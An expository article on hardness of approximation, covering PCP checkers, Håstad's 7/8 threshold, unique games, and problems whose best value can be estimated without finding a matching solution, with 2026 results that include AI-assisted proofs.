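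### A proof checker that reads three bits

*2 to 2 Exposition* states the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem in a hardness version and a proof-checking version. In the hardness version, there is a constant β < 1 such that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction β of the clauses. In the proof-checking version, every "yes" answer in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a randomized program can check by reading only a constant number of its bits.

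We can turn the hardness version into a checker by translating the statement into a formula with a gap and using an assignment to its variables as the proof. The checker picks one clause at random and reads the values of its three variables. A correct proof of a true statement always passes, while any attempted proof of a false statement fails with probability at least 1 − β.

For the other direction, we list every check the program might make. There are only polynomially many, because the program uses O(log n) random bits. Each check is a condition on a few bits of the proof, so the program's highest possible chance of accepting is the largest share of these conditions that a single proof can satisfy. We can then write each condition as a few clauses.

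With β = 0.876, a hundred checks read at most 300 bits, and a false proof passes all of them with a probability of about two in a million, whether the proof has a thousand bits or a billion. By comparison, if an assignment violates one clause of an ordinary formula with a million clauses, a hundred random checks would find the mistake with a probability of only 1 in 10,000.

The first proofs of the theorem date from the early 1990s. Irit Dinur later found one that builds the gap in rounds. It starts with m constraints on pairs of variables. If they can't all hold, at least 1/m of them fail. Each round replaces the constraints with new ones, each of which combines all the old constraints along a short random walk from variable to variable. A new constraint fails if any old one on its walk fails, so the share of failures rises. The new variables have to store more information, so the round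 ends by encoding it in variables with few possible values again, which loses part of the gain. Each round still at least doubles the share of failures until it reaches a fixed constant. For a million constraints this takes at most 20 rounds. Each round also multiplies the size of the instance by a constant C, so log m rounds multiply it by C^(log m) = m^(log C), which is polynomial in m.

### Seven-eighths of the clauses

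In a 2001 paper, Johan Håstad found the exact size of the gap for formulas in which every clause has three different variables. Such a clause is false for only one of the eight combinations of its variables' values, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With 1,000 clauses, random assignments satisfy 875 on average, so some assignment must satisfy at least that many. We can't always do better than 7/8, because if a formula consists of all eight possible clauses on three variables, every assignment violates exactly one of them.

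Håstad proved that for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas of this kind from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses. If ε is 0.001, a predictor can decide SAT if it can tell formulas whose best assignment satisfies all 1,000 of 1,000 clauses from those whose best assignment satisfies at most 876, and can do the same in proportion for longer formulas.

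A program that counts a formula's clauses and prints seven-eighths of that number has an estimation ratio of 7/8. Feige and Jozeph (2014) note in *Separation between Estimation and Approximation* that no polynomial-time method has a better ratio unless P = NP.

The number 7/8 comes from a checker that reads three bits of a proof and tests whether the number of 1s among them is odd (or, for some triples, even). Håstad designed it so that for a true statement some proof passes with probability at least 1 − ε, while for a false statement no proof passes with probability above 1/2 + ε. Writing "x, y and z contain an odd number of 1s" as a formula takes four clauses, which rule out 000, 011, 101 and 110. If the test passes, all four clauses are true, and if it fails, exactly one is false. So when half of the tests fail, an eighth of the clauses are false. This argument separates formulas that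 are almost satisfiable from those in which at most about 7/8 of the clauses can be true at once. Håstad used a more complicated checker to prove the theorem for fully satisfiable formulas.

For parity tests like these, the rough question is also harder than the exact one. The usual method for solving linear equations quickly shows whether all the tests can hold at once. If they can't, it is NP-hard to tell whether 99% of them can hold or at most 51%. As Feige explains in *Approximation Thresholds for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, the best guarantee is then to satisfy half the tests, which a random assignment achieves on average.

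### From a rough value to a satisfying assignment

Suppose we have a predictor with an estimation ratio of 0.88 for formulas with exactly three literals (variables or negated variables) per clause. We want a satisfying assignment for the earlier example F, which is

(x1 or x2)(not x1 or x3)(not x1 or not x3)(not x2 or x3).

We fix the variables one at a time as before. At each step, we put the chosen values into F, apply Håstad's translation to the formula that remains, and run the predictor on the result. If the remaining formula is satisfiable, so is its translation, and the estimate is at least 88% of the clauses. If it isn't, the best value and the estimate are both at most 87.6%. For simplicity, the table assumes that every translated formula has 1,000 clauses, though real ones would be far longer.

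| What we translate | Best value | Possible estimates | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 1,000 | 880 to 1,000 | continue |
| F with x1 = 0 | 1,000 | 880 to 1,000 | x1 = 0 |
| F with x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | at most 876 | at most 876 | x2 = 1 |
| F with x1 = 0, x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | at most 876 | at most 876 | x3 = 1 |

The errors don't compound, because we translate again at every step, which restores the full gap. Translating F once and then fixing variables in the translated formula would not work. A wrong choice there might lower the best value from 1,000 to 990, and the estimate could then be anything from 872 to 990.

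A predictor that is always right to within 12% also lets us find the exact best value and a best solution. "Does some assignment satisfy at least k clauses of this formula?" is a question in NP, so we can translate it into a SAT question and then into a formula with a gap. For a formula with 1,000 three-literal clauses, the best value is between 875 and 1,000, and binary search finds it with seven rough estimates. We can then fix the variables one by one to find an assignment that attains it. Both steps require asking the predictor about much longer formulas than the original.

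Every NP-hardness result for approximation that Feige and Jozeph know of is really a result about estimating the best value, because the translations make that value depend on whether the original formula is satisfiable. The task therefore stays hard when a predictor reports only the value and not a solution, or even only whether the value is at least 88%.

### Thresholds for other problems

Once one problem has a gap, ordinary reductions transfer it to others. To transfer it to the clique problem, we make seven nodes for each clause, one for every combination of values that satisfies it. We link two nodes if they belong to different clauses and don't give any variable conflicting values. Each clique then corresponds to a set of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. So 1,000 clauses become 7,000 nodes, and the largest clique has 1,000 nodes if the formula is satisfiable and at most 876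 if it isn't.

We can widen this gap by making a new network whose nodes are sequences of six old nodes. Two sequences are linked if, in each position, their entries are the same or linked. If the largest clique in the old network has k members, the largest in the new one has k^6. The ratio of 0.876 shrinks to 0.876^6, or about 0.45, so estimating the size of the largest clique to within a factor of 2 is NP-hard. Using longer sequences, we can show the same for any other constant factor.

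With more efficient checkers, Håstad proved hardness up to a factor of n^(1−ε) for networks of n nodes. The proof relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which David Zuckerman removed in 2006. For ε = 1/2 and 10^12 nodes, this would mean confusing a largest clique of a thousand with one of a billion. (The theorem describes growth, so it doesn't establish that any particular size is hard.)

The limits for several problems look like this:

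| What to estimate | Accuracy of a fast method | NP-hard accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| most clauses satisfied, three literals each | ratio 7/8 | ratio 7/8 + ε |
| value of the best cut | ratio 0.8786 | ratio 0.8786 + ε |
| smallest vertex cover | factor 2 | any fixed factor below 2 |
| smallest set cover for n items | factor ln n | factor (1 − ε) ln n |
| largest clique among n nodes | slightly below factor n | factor n^(1−ε) |

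A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link, and a set cover is a group of the given sets that together contain every item. Feige's hardness proof for set cover also assumed more than P ≠ NP, but in 2014 Dinur and David Steurer proved the same limit assuming only P ≠ NP.

Feige points out that each problem in the survey has a family of instances on which the best possible estimate uses only a few easily computed numbers. For set cover, these are the instances in which every set contains d of the n items and every item belongs to equally many sets. The smallest cover then has at least n/d sets and at most about (n/d) ln n. With a million items and sets of 1,000, the range is 1,000 to about 13,800. Unless P = NP, a polynomial-time predictor can't guarantee a substantially narrower range, even by looking at which items the sets contain.

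### The distance to the nearest lattice point

A lattice is the set of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of some given vectors, such as the crossings of a slanted grid. In the closest vector problem, the value question is how near the lattice comes to a given target point. According to the online encyclopedia MathWorld, estimating this distance was known by 2003 to be NP-hard even within factors that grow almost as fast as a power of the number of vectors.

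In August 2026 OpenAI proved NP-hardness for a factor that is a true power of n, n^(1/400). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents the result with a proof in Lean. The factor exceeds 2 only when n is above 2^400, but others soon improved it. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^{1/2-ε} and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) raised it to n^(1/2−ε) for every ε > 0.

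That is almost as far as NP-hardness can go. *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (Gao, 2026) explains that for factors above about 0.37√n, both "yes" and "no" answers to the gap problem have short proofs. If the problem were NP-hard at such a factor, "no" answers to every problem in NP would have short proofs.

Song's translation first writes each clause as an equation. A clause whose three literals have values a, b and c is true exactly when (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c) = 0. With extra variables for the products, the formula becomes a system of quadratic equations, which is then converted into a much larger system of linear equations. A satisfying assignment gives a solution with few nonzero entries. The core of the proof is a procedure that recovers a satisfying assignment from any solution with sufficiently few nonzero entries, so an unsatisfiable formula has no such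 solution. A standard construction then turns the number of nonzero entries into a distance from a lattice.

The translation takes polynomial time, but the polynomial is enormous. Even in Gao's version, which is more efficient than Song's, the number of lattice vectors N grows roughly like n^485 when the gap is N^0.45, where n is the number of variables and clauses in the original SAT formula. The theorem rules out a polynomial-time predictor of the distance unless P = NP, but nobody could use the translation to solve an actual SAT problem.

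### Problems where rough values are cheap

Some other NP-hard problems have no such gap. In the knapsack problem, we choose the items with the highest total value that fit within a weight limit. Finding the exact best value is NP-hard, but only because the items' values can have many digits.

Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to carry alone, and we want an error of at most 1%. We round each item's value down to a multiple of 1/10,000 of the highest value. Together, the 100 items lose less than 1% of the highest value, and so less than 1% of the best total. Measured in these multiples, the rounded values are whole numbers up to 10,000, so no total exceeds a million. We go through the items and record the lightest selection that reaches each total. This takes about 10^8 steps instead of a search through 2^100 selections, and it produces a selection as well as an estimate.

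Delivery rounds are similarly easy to estimate when the towns are points in a plane and distances are straight lines. In 1996, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently proved that a polynomial-time method exists for any fixed percentage error. Arora's method repeatedly divides the map into quarters and lets the route cross each dividing line only a few times, at certain points. If the lines are suitably placed, these restrictions lengthen the shortest round very little. The method then finds the best restricted round by combining partial routes through small squares into routes through larger ones.

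How closely an efficient method can approximate the shortest tour depends on which distances are allowed. If the distances are arbitrary, even getting within a factor of 1,000 is NP-hard. If the towns are points in the plane, an efficient method can get within 1%. The problem lies in between when the only rule is that a detour through a third town never shortens a trip. A known method then gets within 50%, but getting within some small fixed percentage is NP-hard.

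Feige notes that algorithms which get arbitrarily close to the best value search extensively for good solutions, often by combining partial ones as above. By contrast, at a threshold such as 7/8, the best estimate for the hard family needs no search. This is some evidence that accurate predictors of best values tend to contain optimizers, though it covers only algorithms found so far.

### Unique games

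For Max-Cut, the problem of finding a largest cut, Håstad's methods left a gap between the best algorithm and the strongest hardness result. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close this gap. It concerns two-variable equations, which *Hardness of Approximation* writes as x_i − x_j = c modulo some number R. The equations form a "unique" game because each value of one variable leaves exactly one value of the other that satisfies the equation.

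For example, suppose we count modulo 5 and have the equations x1 − x2 = 1, x2 − x3 = 2 and x1 − x3 = 4. The first two imply x1 − x3 = 3, so at most two of the three can hold. If the equations in a system can all hold at once, we can find a solution by choosing a value for one variable and using the equations to work out the others, trying all R starting values if necessary. This method stops working when even 1% of the equations have to fail and we don't know which, because a chain of 70 equations then contains one that fails about half the time.

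Khot's Unique Games Conjecture states that for any small ε and δ, there is a number R of possible values per variable for which it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where at least a 1 − ε fraction of the equations can hold at once from systems where at most a δ fraction can. If the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, then with ε and δ both at 1%, no efficient predictor can always tell whether at least 99% of the equations can hold or at most 1%.

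OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The proof translates 3-SAT formulas into unique games in polynomial time. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, calls the proof's main ingredient "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the Lean version fills 475 files and also proves the PCP theorem and Håstad's result on parity tests from scratch.

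The same release contains direct proofs of the conjecture's best-known consequences, which don't use unique games. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists them:

- For Max-Cut, any estimation ratio above 0.8786 is NP-hard. As recently as August, according to *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch* (2026), the proved limit was 16/17, or about 0.941.
- For vertex cover, any factor below 2 is NP-hard. The earlier limit was √2, or about 1.41.
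- For Min-UnCut, which asks how few links a cut can leave uncut, every constant factor is NP-hard.

Max-Cut and Min-UnCut have the same best solutions. If the best cut of a network with 1,000 links separates 990 of them, it leaves 10 uncut. A fast method can guarantee an estimate of at least 870 for the number of separated links. Unless P = NP, however, no fast method can guarantee an estimate of the number of uncut links to within a factor of 100 on every network. The difficulty of a rough prediction therefore depends on which quantity the predictor reports.

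### One program for every constraint problem

The ratio 0.8786 comes from a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over vectors that computers can solve to any desired precision in polynomial time. Michel Goemans and David Williamson introduced this method for Max-Cut in the 1990s. The program gives each node a vector of length 1 and maximizes the sum of (1 − u·v)/2 over all links, where u and v are the vectors of the two linked nodes. Each term is 1 if the vectors point in opposite directions and 0 if they are equal. A cut is the special case where every node gets one of two opposite vectors, so the program's maximum is at least the value of the best cut.

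A ring of five nodes has an odd number of links, so no cut can separate all five pairs of neighbours, and the best value is 4. The program can place neighbours at an angle of 144°, where each link contributes about 0.905, for a total of 4.52. To turn the vectors into a cut, we draw a random line through the centre (or a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions) and group the nodes by the side they are on. Vectors at 144° end up on different sides with probability 144/180, or 80%, so the cut separates four pairs of neighbours on average.

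For any angle, this probability is at least 0.8786 times the link's contribution. The best cut of any network is therefore between 87.86% and 100% of the program's value. For the ring of five, this range runs from 3.97 to 4.52, and the only whole number in it is 4.

A similar program exists for any constraint satisfaction problem, in which we try to meet as many conditions as possible, each involving a few variables. Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the version for clauses in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT, assuming UGC and P≠NP*. The program chooses vectors and, for each clause, a probability distribution over the values of the clause's variables. The distributions must agree with the vectors on how often each variable is 1 and how often each pair of variables differs, but they don't have to fit together into one assignment.

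For the eight clauses on x1, x2 and x3, the program's value is 8, but the best assignment satisfies 7 clauses, which gives a ratio of 7/8. For the clause that is false only at 000, the program can use 100, 010, 001 and 111, each with probability 1/4. In general, if the combination that makes a clause false has an even number of 1s, the program can use the four combinations with an odd number of 1s, and otherwise the four with an even number. Every clause is then true with probability 1. In either case, each variable is 1 half the time and each pair differs half the time, so the distributions for different clauses agree on the variables and pairs they share.

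Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can estimate the best value of a constraint satisfaction problem with a better guaranteed ratio than this program, unless P = NP. The guaranteed ratio for each problem is the lowest possible ratio between the true best value and the program's value. Raghavendra also showed how to round the program's vectors to an actual solution with almost the same guarantee, so the best fast method for predicting the value can also be used to find a solution nearly as good as the value it guarantees. In the messages that Aaronson quotes, Moshkovitz writes that OpenAI's direct proofs cover all constraint satisfaction problems as well as Max-Cut.

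We can know that the program is optimal without knowing its approximation ratio. Brakensiek and colleagues, who used GPT-6 Astra in their research, prove that the ratio is at most 0.8734 for clauses of mixed lengths. Clauses with 1, 3, 4 or 5 literals are enough to bring it below 7/8. The best algorithm with a complete proof guarantees only 0.7968, so the threshold for formulas with mixed clause lengths is still unknown. Raghavendra's general rounding method is also far from practical, since it tries a huge family of rounding procedures one after another.

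### Results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The thresholds above assume only P ≠ NP, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect them. Other hardness of approximation results relied on the hypothesis to show that computing a rough value takes nearly exponential time, or to cover problems that nobody had proved NP-hard. Some relied on a gap version of the hypothesis, which states that 2^(cn) steps are needed to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which at least some fixed share of the clauses must fail. Any method that decides satisfiability can also distinguish these formulas, so the gap version is false too.

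Moshkovitz and Ran Raz showed in 2008 how to create Håstad's gap while making the formula only slightly longer. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this meant that estimates better than 7/8 took almost as long to compute as exact answers. The same conclusion, with a slightly smaller exponent, still follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which has been proposed as a replacement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

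Mark Braverman, Young Kun Ko and Omri Weinstein proved in 2015 that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total payoff takes about n^(log n) steps. Because their translation turns a formula of length L into a game with only about 2^√L actions, the Satisfiability Hypothesis also rules out polynomial time, though it gives a slightly weaker bound.

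The loss is greater where the proofs needed the full strength of the old assumption:

- Pasin Manurangsi's result on the densest subgraph with k nodes ruled out polynomial-time approximation within a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^c) for some constant c.
- Divesh Aggarwal and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz used the gap version to show that estimating the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice takes exponential time, even within some constant factor.
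- Parinya Chalermsook and colleagues used it for cliques of a fixed size k. They showed that no method taking f(k) × n^c steps, for any function f and constant c, could tell networks with such a clique from networks whose largest clique is far smaller.

The statements themselves may still be true. Computational Complexity notes that the failure of the hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

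Some weaker forms can also be proved from other assumptions. In 2021, Bingkai Lin proved that if no method of the kind Chalermsook and colleagues considered can solve the exact clique problem, then no such method can estimate the clique size within a constant factor. The nearest codeword problem is to find the minimum number of entries we must change to turn a string into a member of a given code. *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems* (2026) cites a theorem that, for every constant γ, telling "at most k changes" from "more than γk" is as hard for such methods as the exact clique problem. Both results hold even if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false.

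### Predictors that have to be right every time

Like other NP-hardness results, these theorems concern predictors that are right on every instance. A predictor could still be accurate in practice even if it fails on the very unusual formulas, networks and lattices that the translations produce.

Narrowing the range of instances doesn't always make prediction easier, though. *Optimal Inapproximability with Universal Factor Graphs* considers 3-SAT formulas in which the variables in each clause are fixed in advance and only the negations vary. For some such patterns, one for each size, the threshold is still 7/8. Even with unlimited time to prepare for one pattern, no predictor can be small, fast and always more accurate than 7/8, unless equally small and fast devices can solve SAT.

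It does help to restrict the problem to dense networks, where each node is linked to at least some fixed share of the others, such as 10%. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Dana Ron proved in 1998 that in such networks we can estimate the size of the best cut to within any fixed percentage, with high probability, by examining the links among a random sample of nodes. The number of nodes we need to sample depends on the desired accuracy but not on the size of the network.

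## Problems whose best value can be estimated without a matching solution

For constraint problems such as Max-Cut, the best fast way to estimate the optimal value also produces a solution nearly as good as the value it guarantees. For some other problems, we can quickly compute a value that some solution is sure to reach, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a solution.

In *On Estimation Algorithms vs Approximation Algorithms*, Feige (2008) explains that the analysis of an algorithm sometimes proves that a good solution exists without showing how to construct it. The algorithm can then report a guaranteed value but not a solution, and Feige calls it an estimation algorithm.

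Suppose we want as high a score as possible, and let opt be the best score on a given instance. An algorithm has estimation ratio ρ if it always outputs a number between ρ·opt and opt. It has approximation ratio ρ if it always outputs a solution with a score of at least ρ·opt. Every approximation algorithm is also an estimation algorithm, because we can compute the score of its solution and report that. (When smaller values are better, as with delivery rounds, the ratios are factors above 1.)

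### A score that doubles

Feige and Jozeph construct a problem for which the two ratios differ. Each instance consists of a formula with exactly three literals per clause and an instance of a total search problem, such as a number to factor. A solution consists of an assignment for the formula and an attempted answer to the search problem. The score is the number of clauses the assignment satisfies, doubled if the attempted answer is correct.

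Suppose a problem consists of a formula with 1,000 clauses, each containing three different variables, and a 2,048-bit product of two primes. A solution scores one point for each clause it satisfies, and the score doubles if it also gives the prime factors. Some assignment satisfies at least 875 clauses, and the factors exist, so the best score is between 1,750 and 2,000. A program that always prints 1,750 therefore achieves an estimation ratio of 7/8 without using the 2,048-bit number. By Håstad's theorem, no polynomial-time program can guarantee a better constant ratio for problems of this kind unless P = NP.

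An assignment that satisfies 875 clauses is also easy to find, but without the factors it scores only 875, which is 7/16 of the best score if the formula is satisfiable.

Now suppose a fast method always scored above 7/16 of the best by some fixed margin. We could use it to find the factors of a number N:

1. Write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when N has a suitable factor beginning with a given string of bits, and apply Håstad's translation to it.
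2. Run the method on the translated formula together with N. If its output includes the factors, stop.
3. Otherwise the score has not doubled. If the original formula is satisfiable, the best score is twice the number of clauses, so the method's assignment must satisfy more than 7/8 of them by a fixed margin. If it isn't satisfiable, no assignment can satisfy that many. Counting the true clauses therefore answers the yes/no question.
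4. Use the answer to fix the next bit of the factor, and repeat.

So the method either outputs the factors or answers enough questions for us to construct them. The same argument works for any total search problem.

Feige and Jozeph can also make the gap as large as they like. If solving each of k total search problems doubles the score, the program that assumes they are all solved still has an estimation ratio of 7/8, but a solver that skips them all is guaranteed only 7/8 × 2^(−k) of the best score. More generally, for any two numbers α < β between 0 and 1, there is a problem whose best estimation ratio is β and whose best approximation ratio is α, assuming that P ≠ NP and that some total search problem cannot be solved in polynomial time.

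### Why the gap requires a hard total search problem

The assumption about total search problems is unavoidable. Suppose a polynomial-time estimator never overestimates and outputs 1,750 for some instance. Then a solution scoring at least 1,750 exists, and we can check a proposed one by computing its score, so finding one is a total search problem. If all total search problems had fast methods, we could always find a solution that matches the estimate, and the two ratios would be equal.

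This also limits how hard it can be to match an estimate. If a coarse predictor is fast and never overestimates the best achievable value, finding a solution as good as its prediction is a total search problem, and so is probably easier than SAT. The argument doesn't apply if the predictor sometimes overestimates, or if it takes exponential time, because then we have no fast way to tell which solutions are good enough.

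### Linear programs that no rounding can match

Many fast estimates come from linear programs. We write a problem as a set of linear constraints on variables that must be 0 or 1, and then let the variables take any value from 0 to 1. Computers can solve this relaxed problem in polynomial time. For a maximization problem, the relaxed best value is at least the original best value, because every solution to the original problem is still allowed.

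For a formula with three literals per clause, we can set every variable to 1/2. The literals of each clause then add up to 1.5, and the program requires only 1 to count a clause as true. The relaxed value therefore always equals the number of clauses. The integrality gap, which is the worst-case ratio of the true best value to the relaxed value, is 7/8 here. Multiplying the relaxed value by 7/8 gives an estimate that never exceeds the true best value.

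To get a solution, we have to round the fractions to zeros and ones. According to the survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, proofs about rounding algorithms typically show that the rounded solution is within some factor of the relaxed value. Such a proof bounds both the integrality gap and the approximation ratio. But Feige and Jozeph show that some linear programs have an integrality gap that no polynomial-time rounding method can match, unless all total search problems are easy.

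Their construction starts with a circuit that checks answers to a total search problem. The circuit consists of NAND gates, whose output is 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A gate with inputs z1 and z2 and output z3 becomes two constraints:

z1 + z2 + z3 ≤ 2μ and z1 + z2 + 2z3 ≥ 2μ.

The variable μ also stands for the output of the whole circuit, and the goal is to maximize it. When μ = 1, a 0/1 assignment satisfies the constraints only if every gate works correctly and the circuit accepts the proposed answer. An acceptable answer always exists, so the best value is 1. The relaxed value is also 1, because we can set μ to 1 and every other variable to 1/2. The estimate is therefore exact, but the fractional solution doesn't depend on the answer to the search problem. The only easy 0/1 solution sets every variable to 0, and its value is 0.

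### Gaps that opened and closed

These examples are artificial, but researchers have met the same difficulty in ordinary optimization problems. The table gives the position at the end of 2026:

| Problem | Value that a proof guarantees | Solution that a fast method finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| shortest round with one-way distances | within a factor of 12.26 | within a factor of 12.26 |
| fair division of gifts | within a factor of 3.4 | within a factor of 4 |
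| scheduling on restricted machines | within a factor of 11/6 | within a factor of 2 |
| formulas covered by the local lemma | all clauses true | all clauses true |
| balancing vectors of length 1 | imbalance below 6.91 | imbalance below 37.54 |

In the asymmetric travelling salesman problem, the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A, as with one-way streets. The usual linear program allows each road to be used a fractional number of times. The total entering each place must equal the total leaving it, and the total entering any group that doesn't include every place must be at least one. The lowest total length under these constraints is a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour.

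In 2010 Asadpour and colleagues used thin trees to find rounds within a factor on the order of log n / log log n of this bound. A tree that connects all the nodes of a network is α-thin if, however we divide the nodes into two groups, it contains at most a fraction α of the links between the two groups. If 40 links join the groups, for example, a 1/10-thin tree contains at most four of them. We can turn a sufficiently thin tree into a round at little extra cost, because the linear program's solution has enough capacity for the return journeys.

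Nima Anari and Shayan Oveis Gharan proved in 2015 that much thinner trees exist. Their result bounded the integrality gap by a fixed power of log log n, so solving the linear program estimates the length of the shortest tour within that factor. But the proof gave no fast way to find the trees, so the best method for constructing a tour still had a much weaker guarantee.

This gap lasted about two years. Ola Svensson, Jakub Tarnawski and László Végh then found a different method that constructs a tour within a constant factor of the linear program's value. For large n, this guarantee was better than even the 2015 estimate. The constant was 506 in the version published in 2020. Vygen (2026), in *Better approximation guarantee for Asymmetric TSP*, lists later improvements to 22 and 17 and lowers the constant below 15. Hajiaghayi and Yun (2026), in *A Common Improved Bound for Asymmetric TSP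 and Path TSP*, lowered it to about 12.26 in November. Each improvement applies to both the estimate and the solution.

OpenAI has since found a polynomial-time construction of thin trees, which also gives a constant factor, though Hajiaghayi and Yun note that the constant is unspecified. Thin trees are unusual because even checking them is hard. In *Thin Tree Verification is coNP-Complete*, Moayyedi (2025) proves that no polynomial-time method can decide whether a given tree is α-thin unless P = NP. The round itself is easy to check, since we only add up its length and compare it with the linear program's value.

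### Dividing gifts and scheduling jobs

In the fair allocation problem, we divide gifts among children so that the child with the least gets as much as possible. Each child wants only some of the gifts, and a gift has the same value to every child who wants it. Nikhil Bansal and Maxim Sviridenko introduced a linear program that assigns each child fractions of bundles of gifts. For a target T, each child's fractions must add up to 1, and each of those bundles must be worth at least T to that child. Across all children, the fractions of bundles containing any one gift can add up to at most 1. The highest feasible T is at least as high as the best minimum achievable when gifts can't be split.

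For example, suppose Anna and Ben both want a large gift worth 2, and all other gifts are worth 1. Anna and Clara both want gifts s1 and s2, while Ben and David both want t1 and t2. Clara also wants c, and David also wants d. The program can reach T = 2 with every bundle at a fraction of 1/2:

| Child | Half of this bundle | Half of this bundle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | large gift | s1, s2 |
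| Ben | large gift | t1, t2 |
| Clara | s1, c | s2, c |
| David | t1, d | t2, d |

In a real division, only one child gets the large gift. If Anna gets it, Ben needs both t1 and t2 to reach 2, which leaves David with only d. So some child always gets at most 1, and the program's value is twice the true value.

Boehmer and Huang (2026), in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, trace the history of bounds on the worst ratio. Feige proved in 2008 that the ratio is at most some constant, but the proof gave no way to find who should receive each gift. Bernhard Haeupler, Barna Saha and Aravind Srinivasan later made the proof constructive. Asadpour, Feige and Amin Saberi used local search to lower the bound to 4. Their argument shows that a good division exists, but the search may take exponentially many steps to find it. Polynomial-time methods came within a factor of 12.33 in 2015, about 6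 in 2018 and about 4 in 2019, roughly matching the earlier bound.

By then the estimate had improved again. The bound fell to 3.833, 3.808, 3.534 in 2023 and 3.4 in November 2026, but none of these results gave a fast way to find the division. The proofs of the latest bounds use a network with a node for every bundle that would satisfy a child. Two nodes are linked if their bundles are for different children and share a gift. A suitable division is a choice of one node per child with no links between them. Penny Haxell and Tibor Szabó treat the sets of unlinked nodes as parts of a geometric shape. If the shape has few enough holes for every group of children, a topological theorem guarantees that such a choice exists. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find it, and the number of bundles can be exponential.

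Restricted scheduling is similar, except that we assign jobs to machines and want the last machine to finish as early as possible. Each job can run only on certain machines. In 1990, Jan Karel Lenstra, David Shmoys and Éva Tardos published a method with an approximation ratio of 2 and proved that achieving any ratio below 3/2 is NP-hard. Svensson showed in 2011 that a linear program over bundles of jobs estimates the best finishing time within a factor of 33/17, or about 1.94. Klaus Jansen and Lars Rohwedder improved this factor to 11/6, or about 1.83, in 2017.

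No known polynomial-time method constructs schedules within a fixed ratio below 2 for all such problems. Xefteris (2026), in *From Estimates to Schedules*, calls this one of the few known exceptions to the rule that the best estimation and approximation ratios coincide. The accuracy of the estimate is also uncertain, since the true integrality gap could be anywhere from 3/2 to 11/6, according to *A minimum witness for the 3/2 configuration-linear-program gap in two-weight graph balancing* (2026). When jobs come in only two sizes, polynomial-time methods do get slightly below 2, using a rounding technique first developed for fair allocation (*Santa Claus meets Makespan and Matroids*, 2023).

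Xefteris shows how to turn an estimate of the best finishing time into a schedule if we also have a guess at which machine should do each job, which the estimate alone does not provide. The estimate T must be no lower than the best finishing time. If E is the total length of the jobs we would have to move from their guessed machines to finish by time T, we can find such a schedule by trying possible repairs to the guess. This takes about m^O(E) × E^O(E) steps for m machines, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of jobs, so it is feasible only if the guess is nearly right.

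### Existence proofs that became algorithms

The Lovász local lemma, which Paul Erdős and László Lovász published in 1975, shows that a solution exists when each condition is unlikely to fail and interacts with few others. If every clause of a formula has ten different variables, a random assignment violates any given clause with probability 1/1,024. By the lemma, the formula is satisfiable if each clause shares variables with at most 375 others. A program can therefore prove such a formula satisfiable by counting how many others each clause overlaps, without finding a satisfying assignment.

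Drawing random assignments until one works is hopeless, since even for a million clauses with no variables in common, each attempt has about a 10^(−424) chance of success. When clauses share variables, we can't solve each one separately either. In 2009 Robin Moser and Gábor Tardos proved that a simple procedure works. It starts with a random assignment, then repeatedly picks any violated clause and draws new random values for its variables until no clause is violated. With a million clauses that each overlap with 375 others, this takes at most about 2,700 redraws on average.

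Before that, the lemma sometimes guaranteed solutions that nobody knew how to find efficiently. Feige's survey of approximation thresholds gives the example of splitting a network into as many groups as possible so that every node has a neighbour in each group other than its own. For a million nodes with 1,000 neighbours each, a random split gives about 72 groups, ignoring smaller corrections. The lemma guarantees that a split into about 145 groups exists, but when Feige wrote the survey in 2002, nobody knew how to find one in polynomial time.

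Discrepancy theory has a similar history. Suppose we divide n people into two teams and want to balance n characteristics, such as being left-handed or speaking French. A random division leaves some characteristic out of balance by on the order of √(n log n). Joel Spencer proved in 1985 that some division keeps every imbalance below 6√n, but his counting argument doesn't identify the division. Bansal found a polynomial-time method in 2010. It starts with everyone halfway between the teams and moves them in small random steps, fixing people's places as they reach one team or the other. The proof that it works still relied on Spencer's result. Shachar Lovett and Raghu Meka removed this dependence in 2012.

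A more general problem by János Komlós replaces the people with vectors of length at most 1. We give each vector a plus or minus sign and want every coordinate of the sum to stay small. Wojciech Banaszczyk proved a bound on the order of √(log n) in 1998, but no efficient algorithm matched it until 2016 (Hollom, *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, 2026). Komlós had conjectured that a constant bound is enough, however many vectors and coordinates there are. In September 2026 Guo, Fang and Lu proved this with a constant of about 7.52, using an AI research agent called Odin.

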